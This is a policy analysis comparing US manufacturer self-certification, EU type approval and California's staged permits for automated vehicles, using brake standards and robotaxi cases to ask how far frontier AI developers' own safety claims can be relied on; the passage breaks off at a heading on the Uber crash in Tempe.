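# Manufacturer self-certification of automated vehicles and its lessons for frontier AI oversight

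## Self-certification, approval and the systems they apply to

Under self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its product meets a legal standard, and no official approves the product before sale. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover areas such as brakes, lamps, seat belts and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets those standards and oversees recalls, but it does not approve or certify vehicles. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of car before anyone may sell it.

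Both methods developed around mechanical parts. Cars now carry software that does some or all of the driving, and regulators have to decide whose claims to accept about how well it drives. They face a similar decision about the most capable AI models, because the companies that train these models do much of the safety testing themselves.

### Ways of deciding whether a product may be used

An attestation is any formal statement by a company about its own product or conduct. Self-certification is narrower because it requires a legal standard that makes the statement true or false, as when a carmaker certifies that its brakes meet the legal requirements. Announcing that a product is safe is merely an attestation if no law defines "safe".

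A permit from an authority allows a named company to carry on an activity, usually in a stated place and under stated conditions. The authority can later tighten the conditions or suspend the permit. Type approval applies to the product instead of the operator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines it as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the technical and administrative requirements. The authority judges the type from samples and documents, and the manufacturer may then produce hundreds of thousands of copies.

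Other tools work only once the product is in use. Governments can make companies report accidents, as a US federal order now does for automated driving. In a recall, the manufacturer must by law notify owners of a defect or noncompliance and remedy it, now often with a software update. Noncompliance means that the car violates a particular standard, but a car can meet every standard and still have a dangerous defect. Liability lets injured people sue the manufacturer for damages, which gives manufacturers a reason to be careful even where no rule applies.

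*Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, describes the European and American systems as two different regulatory models because only the European one requires approval before marketing. This is correct but incomplete. Each government also uses several of the other tools, and that mix matters as much as which model the system is classified under.

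### The example of a car's brakes

*Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* (FMVSS 135), the American brake rule published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres. For cars too slow to reach that speed, the limit is S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V², where V is the test speed in km/h and S is the stopping distance in metres. This formula also gives 70 metres at 100 km/h. During the test, the brakes start at between 65 and 100 °C, the force on the pedal stays between 65 and 500 newtons, the wind speed is at most 5 metres per second, and the track has a specified grip. The driver makes six stops, and the car passes if at least one is within the limit.

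European cars meet the same number through a different process. Their braking rule is *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A comparison of braking rules on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the same formula for the regulation's cold-brake test at 100 km/h. The two systems can therefore set the same standard for brakes but differ in who checks them and when.

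In the United States the manufacturer does its own testing and certifies the car. NHTSA later buys a selection of new cars from ordinary dealers, to get the same cars customers would, and pays independent laboratories to test them. A failed test starts an investigation that can end in a recall. In Europe the manufacturer first applies for approval. It provides drawings and a list of components, and submits a representative car to a technical service, a testing body designated by the approval authority. If the car passes, the authority grants an approval number. The authority normally checks the production controls at each factory once every two years, and it can withdraw the approval if the cars being produced no longer match the approved type.

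Even so, the European procedure depends on the manufacturer's word in several places. Officials do not test each car. Instead, the manufacturer issues a "certificate of conformity" for every vehicle, which under the European Union's definition certifies that the vehicle conforms to the approved type. Under the UNECE regulation, the manufacturer also simply confirms, at the time of approval, that automatic braking turns on the stop lamps when it should. Countries have not yet agreed on a uniform test for failures in the system that carries the driver's command to the brakes, so the manufacturer supplies its own analysis of possible failures and discusses it with the technical service until the two agree. A laboratory can measure a stopping distance without relying on the manufacturer, but it cannot check a list of possible electronic failures that way, so the approval authority has to start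 from the manufacturer's account.

Both the EU and the United States also check vehicles after sale. *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*, a set of questions and answers on the 2018 regulation, mentions spot checks by member states on at least one car for every 40,000 new registrations. Self-certification relies more on checks after sale. When the consultancy CSES evaluated the European rules, it found no support for an American-style system. People expected such a system to need many more of these checks and to lead to more litigation and higher insurance costs. They were right that more of the work happens after sale under self-certification, though they were used to the European system.

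American brake recalls show both the strength and the limits of correcting things afterwards:

- In June 2026 Chrysler recalled 11,980 Jeep Grand Wagoneers because faulty software could disable electronic stability control and brake assist. According to the recall record, *Loss of electronic stability control & brake assist/fmvss 126 & 135* (2026), the cars failed two federal standards, one of them the brake standard. Their maker had certified them to both.
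- Some Volvo hybrid and electric cars could lose all braking while going downhill. NHTSA urged owners to install an over-the-air update at once, after at least one serious incident.
- Ford began notifying the owners of 2,345 vehicles in June 2025 about a sudden loss of brake function. By January 2026 it had repaired 1,882 of them, or four in five, as NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V401* (2026) records.

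A recall can correct a fault that no one caught before sale, but only after people have been driving the cars, and some owners never bring theirs in for repair.

The American and European systems both accept the manufacturer's word on some matters, so the difference between them is not simply whether they trust the manufacturer. A carmaker's statement about its brakes is useful mainly because the law sets a numerical requirement, any competent laboratory can repeat the test, the inspector can buy the product from a shop, and the carmaker must repair the car if the statement turns out to be false.

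Driverless cars already fit this system poorly. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed adapting the brake standard to vehicles without pedals, and NHTSA (2026) later gave the public 30 more days to comment. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International in August 2026, explained that the 70-metre limit would stay. But a test driver in these vehicles has no pedal to press, and the industry has not agreed which electronic signal counts as a panic stop, so the proposal lets each manufacturer specify one. The test also begins only when the software sends the command to brake, so it does not measure whether the software detected a child in the road or sent the command in time.

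A car that brakes too late could therefore fully meet the brake standard. NHTSA would still have its power over defects, because automated driving systems count as motor vehicle equipment under federal safety law. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order, restates this. The part of the car that decides when to brake is less regulated. Its maker has a general duty to sell nothing unreasonably dangerous and faces consequences if it does.

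### Who watches the road

The usual vocabulary for driving software comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an association of engineers. It defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5, according to which parts of the driving the human does and which the system does.

NHTSA classes Level 2, formally "partial driving automation", as driver assistance, along with the simpler Level 1. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the human watches the road and must notice and respond to hazards such as a stalled lorry or a cyclist. In the agency's words, the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". At Level 3 the system watches the road, but a human must stay ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4 the system must also handle its own failures, if necessary by stopping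 the car, and anyone inside is a passenger. Level 5 is like Level 4 but with no limits on where or when the system can drive. The term "automated driving system" covers only Levels 3, 4 and 5.

The design of the system determines these roles, regardless of how people use it. Someone who reads messages while a Level 2 system steers is neglecting their role but is still the driver. SAE International means this in a technical sense and leaves legal responsibility to the law. A manufacturer therefore vouches for very different things at Level 2 and Level 4. At Level 2, its claim is about a car with an attentive person in it, and it can blame that person after a crash, whereas at Level 4 there is nobody else to blame.

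The manufacturer also chooses the level, a decision SAE International leaves to the company that makes the feature. SAE notes that the information needed to classify a feature "cannot be empirically derived". An inspector could watch two cars drive identically down the same street and be unable to tell that one is at Level 2 and the other at Level 4. The label is therefore itself an attestation, made before any question of safety comes up.

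The operating domain, which engineers call the operational design domain, is the set of places and conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), the first version of the reporting order, lists geography, weather, time of day, traffic and type of road as possible limits. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The manufacturer also sets these limits, and a Level 4 system should not start outside them.

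Much of a Level 4 claim's credibility comes from the conditions it excludes. Claiming that a shuttle can drive itself around one corporate campus is much more modest than claiming that it can drive itself around Boston in January, and testers can cover the campus fairly thoroughly.

### General-purpose AI and what its developer might attest

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many kinds of task and that companies build into many products. Familiar examples are the models behind today's chatbots and coding agents. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models.

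*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early and detailed proposal for regulating such companies. Its contributors included academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It covers models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out very damaging cyberattacks, or deceiving the people who are supposed to control them. Its proposed safety standards indicate what a developer might have to attest.

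The most obvious thing a developer might attest to is its test results, including what it looked for, how, and what the model could do. It might also attest to safeguards, such as further training that makes a model more likely to refuse dangerous requests. Finally, it might attest that it has followed its own safety policy, a document that sets out in advance which findings would lead it to add protections or hold a model back. This last claim is about the company's conduct, so nobody can confirm it by examining the model.

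All of these are harder to define and measure than a stopping distance. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that standards for the safe development and release of frontier models were "nascent", and that no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed. They also warned that new information, or new techniques for getting more out of a model, could change the assessment after release. A statement that was accurate in March might be wrong by June even if the developer has changed nothing. A general-purpose model also has no operating domain in the carmaker's sense. Its developer may forbid certain uses, but other firms build the model into their own products, possibly in safety-critical industries, and the developer cannot have tested it in every product.

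For enforcement, the same authors considered tools similar to those governments use for vehicles: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with the power to investigate and fine, and a licence that a developer would need before releasing a model or even before training it. They thought self-regulation alone would probably not be enough. They were also wary of licences and would keep them for the most dangerous activities, partly because early rules could lock in poor tests and burden small firms most. Several of the authors worked for companies that such rules would bind, which is a reason to read their caution about licensing with some care, though their doubts about self-regulation went against their employers' interests.

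### The question and four answers to it

Automated vehicles are a useful source of evidence on how far governments and the public can rely on what a frontier developer says about its own models, and on what else would be needed to make those statements reliable. Governments have allowed broadly similar vehicles onto public roads under quite different arrangements, and the public record of failures at Uber, Cruise, Tesla, Zoox and Waymo shows what each arrangement caught and missed.

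People who favour self-certification with recalls would let the company, which knows the product best, declare it fit for sale, and have the government test, investigate and order repairs afterwards. Advocates of staged permits would make a company earn permission for each stage, from supervised testing to commercial service, and let the authority that grants permission withdraw it. Supporters of prior approval want an official body to examine the evidence and agree before any member of the public is put at risk. Under the newest approach, published commitments, which lawmakers have begun to apply to frontier AI, the developer writes and publishes its own safety policy and is held accountable if it doesn't follow it.

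## The case for self-certification backed by recalls: the US federal model

The law behind self-certification in the United States is the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, or Safety Act. It lets NHTSA set standards that every new vehicle must meet, and make a manufacturer recall vehicles that have a safety defect, even if no standard covers the fault. Defenders of the American model rely on this combination because the standards leave most of the design to the manufacturer, while the defect power deals with dangers that no standard anticipated.

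### From the standard to the recall

More than 60 FMVSS are in force. Under the Act, each must be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and state its requirements in objective terms. A 1966 House of Representatives report explained that compliance was to be a question "answered by objective measurements and without recourse to any subjective determination" (quoted in NHTSA, 2020). A federal appeals court applied that idea in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), when it sent back part of a rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for every laboratory to get the same result.

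The U.S. Code requires the manufacturer to certify to the dealer, at delivery, that each vehicle complies with all applicable standards, and to fix a permanent label to the vehicle. No one may issue the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", they have reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect.

The duty to build a compliant car is separate from the duty to take care in certifying it. A company that tested thoroughly but still built a car that fails must stop selling it, notify the owners and repair it free of charge, though it may avoid a fine because it took care. A company that certified carelessly can face penalties for the certificate itself. How much care is reasonable depends partly on the company's resources, so NHTSA may expect less from a small manufacturer than from a large one, but their cars must meet the same standard.

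NHTSA has tested certified vehicles since 1968. Each year its compliance office chooses models and buys them from dealers through competitive bidding. It collects separately sold equipment from factories, distribution centres and shops. The office publishes its laboratory procedures so that manufacturers know how it will test, and encourages them to leave a margin by testing more strictly. It warns that passing the published procedure does not guarantee compliance, because the procedure may be less strict than the standard.

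If a vehicle fails a test, the manufacturer can examine it, check the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory staff. A NHTSA engineer analyses the data, and the office then closes the file or opens a formal compliance investigation. If the manufacturer refuses a recall, a senior official can make an initial decision of noncompliance. The agency then holds a public hearing, and its Administrator can make the decision final. Few cases go that far, because most manufacturers agree to a recall without formal steps.

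For cars that dealers have not yet sold, the manufacturer must instead immediately buy them back at the price the dealer paid, plus transport and at least 1 percent a month, or supply the parts needed to fix them. The company that made the false statement thus compensates the dealer who relied on it.

NHTSA can test only a sample of models, but one failed test can lead to the repair of every car of that type. The agency says its programme gives manufacturers a strong incentive to control quality. That is plausible for faults that a laboratory can measure, but less so for a fault that appears once in a million kilometres.

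### The power over defects

The Act defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents and of death or injury in an accident. A vehicle with a defect related to safety in this sense is subject to essentially the same recall as one that violates a standard.

Courts have made defects fairly easy to prove. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, including foreseeable abuse by owners. NHTSA did not have to identify the engineering cause. The ruling is useful for driving software because a regulator can count the times a car drives past a stopped school bus without knowing which part of the program caused it.

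In its 2020 notice, NHTSA explained how the two powers fit together. One standard covers a side crash into a pole and limits the head injury criterion, a number calculated from the acceleration of a dummy's head, to 1,000. If a car scores 850, the agency cannot call its side protection defective because of that score alone, since the agency itself set the acceptable level. It could still act if the protection worked only sporadically or wore out early.

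A standard can also support a defect case when NHTSA cannot run the official test. For example, a flame may not spread across the materials inside a car faster than 102 millimetres a minute, and the test normally calls for a sample 356 millimetres long. If a car contained no piece large enough for the test frame, but the material caught fire at once, NHTSA could still seek a recall.

A standard gives manufacturers some protection because they can point to a passing score. Manufacturers of driving software have no such score, and NHTSA can question anything the software does on the road.

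### Why Congress chose this model, and how recalls came to dominate it

Congress passed the Safety Act after a rise in road deaths and a public outcry over car design, which the lawyer Ralph Nader had fuelled with *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). Until then, carmakers had largely decided how safe to make their cars. Congress wanted binding rules quickly, so it ordered the first federal standards by the end of January 1967, based on existing standards. The government did not have the large inspectorate it would have needed to approve every model before it went on sale. Self-certification also kept responsibility with the company that designed the car.

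The original Act required manufacturers to notify owners of defects but not to pay for repairs. Congress added the requirement to pay in 1974. By then, NHTSA already found recalls easier than issuing rules.

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst attributed this change largely to the courts. Judges who reviewed a new standard wanted objective tests and detailed justifications, as in the Chrysler case, so the agency could spend years on a rule and then lose it in court. In a recall case, judges faced the more familiar question of whether parts had broken and people could get hurt. The agency usually won these cases, so it shifted its effort to recalls. Mashaw and Harfst saw this as a retreat, because Congress had created the agency to prevent injuries through better design.

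The brake standard shows how slow rulemaking can be. NHTSA proposed it in May 1985 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Hydraulic Brake Systems; Passenger Car Brake Systems* (1985) and issued the final rule under the same title (1995) almost ten years later. Brakes were a mature technology with well-understood physics, whereas a company developing driving software could replace its whole system several times in ten years. People who want to deploy first can cite the delay as a reason not to wait for rules, but it also gives their critics a reason to doubt that the rules will ever catch up.

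### Certifying a car that NHTSA cannot test

In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a manufacturer could not certify compliance with a standard unless the agency had some way of verifying it. Google had asked about a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA could not run some of its tests on such a car. Its test of electronic stability control, for example, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern. Google would have had to install controls the car did not need, seek an exemption or wait for new tests.

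NHTSA reversed this in its notice of December 2020. It argued that a standard consists of the performance it requires, and that the test procedure is only the agency's way of measuring that performance. NHTSA must judge a car by the official test whenever it can run that test, but the manufacturer may rely on a computer simulation or an engineering analysis if it exercises reasonable care and the car meets the requirement. NHTSA had taken this view since at least the early 1970s, and it criticised its 2016 letter for departing from it without acknowledging the change.

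The notice changes little for ordinary cars, because a failed NHTSA test still counts as evidence of noncompliance, whatever method the manufacturer used to certify the car. For a car that does not fit the test, NHTSA said it might examine the manufacturer's documents, repeat the manufacturer's own tests, run the parts of the official test that still worked, or use its engineering judgement. It accepted that a manufacturer might certify something the agency could not verify with its own procedures.

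The legal argument is good, because Congress told NHTSA to regulate performance, and requiring every car to fit the agency's steering machine would regulate design. But the change weakens the certificate. If no independent laboratory can repeat the test, the inspector has to start with evidence that the company selected, gathered by a method it chose. European officials face a similar problem when they discuss electronic brake failures with a carmaker, but they do so before the car goes on sale. This became a practical problem in the US when Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, certified a vehicle without manual controls and NHTSA questioned the certification.

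A manufacturer cannot certify a car that lacks equipment that a standard requires, however well the car performs.

### The brake standard without a pedal

FMVSS 135, as published in the eCFR, has a requirement of this kind. Besides setting stopping distances, it requires a foot control for the service brakes, the ones that slow a car in normal driving. A car with no brake pedal violates the standard even if it stops in half the permitted distance. NHTSA used this example in 2020. The manufacturer of such a car needs an exemption or a new rule. If the standard did not require a foot control, the manufacturer could certify the car even though the official test involves pressing a pedal.

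Under the rule NHTSA proposed on 26 June 2026, the brake pedal requirement would apply only to vehicles with manual driving controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that in other vehicles, the "service brake control" would be the component that converts the software's electronic command into braking force. The present standard measures stopping distance from the point where force is applied to the control. In a car without a pedal, the measurement would begin when the software transmits its command. NHTSA considers the two starting points equivalent for safety.

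The braking command would also have to come from a system on board, so a company could not build a car that depends entirely on a remote operator and a working data connection to brake.

Further changes follow from the absence of a driver. The brake warning lamp would have to be visible from every seat, so that passengers can decide whether to use the vehicle. It would no longer have to light when the parking brake is on, because the software tracks that. NHTSA would also stop requiring parking brakes to work by friction, including in ordinary cars. The brakes would still have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20 percent slope and stay engaged by mechanical means alone.

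Removing the brake pedal could also improve safety, because a passenger might press it by accident and override the driving software, as the law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA's Administrator, Jonathan Morrison, made a broader case in the agency's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, saying the agency was removing "pointless barriers to innovative designs" while strengthening the requirements that matter for safety.

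The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, was not persuaded. In its *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026), it argued that police and rescue crews need manual controls to handle a driverless car in an emergency, especially if the car has stopped working. It also objected that NHTSA had not specified how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop, or what the software should do in response. NHTSA intends to address this through its defect authority for now and through performance standards later, but AAMVA wanted the details settled before manufacturers removed the brake pedal.

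Recalls are a poor way to address the problem rescue crews face, which only a common rule can solve. Before they reach the scene, firefighters need to know how to immobilise a car. If every company chose a different method, the variety would be dangerous even if no individual car had a defect.

### The argument for deploying first

In a 2026 speech reported in Zoldi's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*, Morrison defended the American model more generally, calling it "elegant and effective". Under this model, a company may deploy a new technology unless and until it proves unsafe, whereas approval systems make the company wait for a regulator to specifically authorise the technology. If the technology does prove unsafe, NHTSA can use its defect and recall powers whether or not a standard applies, so the regulator does not have to understand every invention in advance.

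Delaying approval also leads to deaths if automated cars are safer than human drivers. Police in the United States record about six million crashes a year, and road deaths rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to more than 43,000 in 2021. Roughly a third of road deaths involve alcohol or drugs, and around 30 percent involve speeding. Alcohol and drugs cannot impair software, and its developer can program it to obey speed limits. An approval authority has reason to be too cautious, because it will certainly be blamed for a crash involving a car it approved but is unlikely to be blamed for deaths caused by delay.

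This is the best argument for the model, but it depends on automated cars being safer than human-driven ones. Software can make mistakes that a sober human would not, and the manufacturer's certificate contains no evidence about how often it does. Comparing crash rates could show whether a given system is safer, but only after it has driven a great many miles.

The federal government has made the model part of its industrial policy. On 3 September 2026 the Department of Transportation published *America Leads* (2026), a national strategy for automated vehicles focused on fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The department's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, quotes Duffy as saying it would "empower our innovators to build faster, smarter and safer than ever before". The strategy's four goals are safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation,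 and corridors that work across state borders.

The strategy creates no binding obligations. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, says the strategy promises faster decisions on exemptions and more changes to standards that assume a human driver. The strategy also commits the department to seeking recognition of American self-certification in foreign markets. The department had already preferred self-certification to type approval in *Automated Vehicles 3.0* (2018), where it said it would continue to promote the approach internationally.

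Recognition could mean that a foreign authority accepts an American manufacturer's certificate instead of approving the vehicle itself. This is easy to imagine for brakes, since American and European rules already share a stopping distance at 100 km/h. It is harder to imagine for automated driving, because no federal standard yet defines what the certificate would certify. A foreign authority would have to rely on the company's general assurances and on NHTSA's willingness to step in later. But the department plans standards for driving competence, and NHTSA has been helping to shape a United Nations regulation on automated driving.

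Similar ideas have supporters in wider technology policy. *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles*, from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, urges the government to preserve "permissionless innovation" in the sector. The policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised that phrase in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to show that it would cause serious harm.

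The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a related conclusion about AI from different premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change society gradually, which would give institutions time to learn from experience. They want governments to gather evidence and build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They are sceptical of efforts to keep powerful models in a few hands, but they support rules for particular uses.

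Learning from results works well when early failures are limited and someone notices them. Truck wheels break one at a time, and each broken wheel gives investigators evidence. The argument is weaker for the severe risks that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the first clear result could be a catastrophe.

### What the certificate leaves out

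The main objection to relying on the federal model for driverless cars is that the FMVSS do not cover how well a system drives. A robotaxi's label does not certify that the car will stop at a red light. NHTSA concedes this in its brake proposal, which, Sidley notes, does not address whether the car brakes when surrounding traffic requires it.

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h can brake to a stop in 70 metres, but its software takes one second too long to recognise a stationary lorry. The car travels almost 28 metres in that second, so it needs about 98 metres to stop. It still passes the braking test, because the test measures only the distance travelled after braking begins.

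Under the existing rules, federal officials also examine driverless cars for a reason that has little to do with driving. A company that removes the pedals needs an exemption from NHTSA, but if it puts the same software into an ordinary car and keeps the pedals, it can certify the car in the usual way. In 2026 NHTSA granted its first exemption for the commercial use of purpose-built robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. NHTSA says its proposed changes to the brake standard and several others may eventually make individual exemptions unnecessary. That would remove an outdated obstacle, but also an occasion for federal officials to consider a driverless vehicle before it enters service.

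Defenders reply that NHTSA's power to act on safety defects fills the gap. Morrison said the agency "will not be shy" about using that power, and it has opened several investigations into developers of automated vehicles and pushed for recalls. The behaviour it has observed ranges from cars stopping in traffic lanes for long periods to more dangerous actions. Fischer explains that under the new strategy, a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also count as evidence of a safety defect. Since no standard for driving exists, a company cannot defend its software by showing that it passed one, and in that respect NHTSA's authority over driving software is broader than its authority over brakes.

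NHTSA's defect power is broad, but it is of little use if the agency does not know what has happened. NHTSA usually uses it after the public has been exposed to the danger, and needs enough evidence to show a pattern. Federal auditors have criticised how the agency handles defect investigations. The law also requires a manufacturer to start a recall when it decides "in good faith" that its vehicle does not comply or has a safety defect, so the system depends on the company's honesty after the sale as well as before it. Without an agreed measure of good driving, the company and the agency can reasonably disagree about how many missed red lights amount to an unreasonable risk.

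In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, to obtain more information. Participating companies would have reported more about their vehicles and operations, and independent assessors would have helped judge safety. In return, the companies could have received exemptions from some standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on the day it published the brake rule, because it expected few companies to join. Companies that can already put their cars on the road have little reason to volunteer for closer inspection. According to Crowell & Moring, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit organisation, had wanted the programme to be mandatory.

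The national strategy leaves the division of responsibility between the federal government and the states unchanged. NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the states test and license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law. Driving software is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job, and a state that wants proof that the software can drive competently before allowing it on the road has to demand that proof itself.

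## The case for permits in stages: California and other states

California has the most extensive rules of the states that require evidence before a driverless car may use their roads. A company's first permit there requires a trained person behind the wheel. The company needs a second permit to remove that person and a third to offer a commercial service.

The Safety Act bars states from setting a different standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that an FMVSS already covers. It is unclear how this rule applies to driverless cars. California requires them to have a two-way voice link for emergency crews and an indicator showing that the software is driving. The law firm Covington (2026) thinks NHTSA's authority might override such design requirements.

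### California's three permits

California's legislature authorised testing in 2012 with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and can take over at any moment. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has regulated driverless testing and commercial service since 2018 and rewrote its rules in April 2026.

The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the conditions for the first permit, which covers testing with a safety driver. The company must first test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the intended operating domain, and must itself conclude that they are safe enough to test on public roads. It must show that it can pay $5 million in damages and tell the DMV which software version each car runs. It must also certify that every safety driver has completed its training and has an acceptable record, including no conviction for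 drunk driving in the past ten years. The company may carry passengers but not charge them.

The second permit allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat. Before a company can get it, an ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver, throughout the operating domain. The company gives the DMV its records of crashes, system failures and hard braking from the year before the application. It certifies that the system is Level 4 or 5, that its staff can monitor the car continuously, and that the software is designed to obey traffic law. It also certifies that the car meets the FMVSS or has a federal exemption, so the state permit depends partly on the federal self-certification. The company publishes a plan that tells police and fire crews how to approach, immobilise and move the car.

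The third permit is for deployment, which includes selling cars or rides to the public. A driverless car must first drive another 50,000 miles, this time without a safety driver. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its operating domain and that the car stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The company must also certify that, based on its own tests, it is satisfied that the cars are safe for California's roads. Whoever completes the supporting plans and reports signs them under penalty of perjury.

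DMV staff first check that an application is complete and then review its substance. They can ask for more data and consult outside experts. To approve deployment, the department must be satisfied, based on the information submitted, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Covington notes that the rules do not define this term. The DMV reviews evidence that the company collected about the car and does not give the car a driving test.

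Most companies have not moved past the first permit stage. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver in June 2026, and six had received permits to test without one. Only a handful had ever received permission to deploy.

### What changed in April 2026

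Under the 2018 rules, a company did not have to drive any set distance before applying for the next permit. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release announcing the change, gives the new minimum for each phase of testing as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase can come from other states. California had previously banned driverless vehicles above 10,000 pounds, so the rules also open the state to driverless lorries.

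Tests over these distances can expose software that is plainly unready, but they are too short to show that a car drives better than a person. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about six million recorded crashes. If each crash has one driver at fault, human drivers cause a recorded crash about once every 530,000 miles. Software that caused crashes twice as often would cause an average of 0.38 in the 100,000 miles that a driverless car needs before deployment. It would have about a 68 percent chance (e^(−0.38)) of causing none, even if no safety driver intervened during the first half. Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest robotaxi operator, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, which is enough to compare it with human drivers.

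The new rules therefore also require a safety case with every application. The company has to argue, with evidence, that the car stays safe when a component fails or when every component works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. The safety case must also cover cybersecurity, the AI itself and daily operations, including how the company trains remote staff and investigates crashes. Some companies objected that this went beyond the industry's usual definition of a safety case, but the DMV overruled them.

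The department also stopped requiring companies to report an annual count of "disengagements", the occasions when a human or the system switched off automated driving. Companies must now report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, failures that stop the system from driving reliably, and total mileage. During testing they also report hard braking. The rules define this as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more.

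Stuck driverless cars had become a serious nuisance. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies now have to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must then direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. A car that blocks a fire engine may comply with every FMVSS, so stuck cars are a natural subject for the authorities that manage the streets to regulate.

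Police also had no one to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Since 1 July 2026, according to Covington, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reports a clear danger of injury. According to the Assembly's briefing, this arrangement has two weaknesses. The rules set no penalty for a notice, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence. Police also do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may learn of a violation only if the manufacturer forwards the notice.

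The last major change gave the DMV milder sanctions. It can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating domain, or require a person in the car again. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and according to the briefing it had acted against just two companies. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its driverless permits in 2023. Pony.ai lost its driverless permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. A tiny rounding error had made the software register the car's location as wrong and shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A federal recall of three vehicles followed.

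### A separate permit to carry passengers

The DMV decides whether a car may drive without a human. To run a taxi service with that car, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates companies that carry passengers for hire. The commission's *Draft Resolution TL-19144*, on an application from Waymo, lists an active DMV deployment permit among the requirements. The company must also submit a passenger safety plan. When the DMV allowed Waymo to operate in a much larger part of the state, CBS News reported that Waymo's planned San Diego service still needed the commission's approval.

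The second permit gives local governments another chance to object, though they may not succeed. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's plan to operate commercially throughout the city, citing emergency calls about cars that blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. That August, the commission approved round-the-clock paid service by Waymo and Cruise. Within days, more cars obstructed emergency crews and the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. One agency had expanded the service just before another cut it back, which is a disadvantage of dividing the decision between them.

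### Uber, Arizona and the Tempe crash

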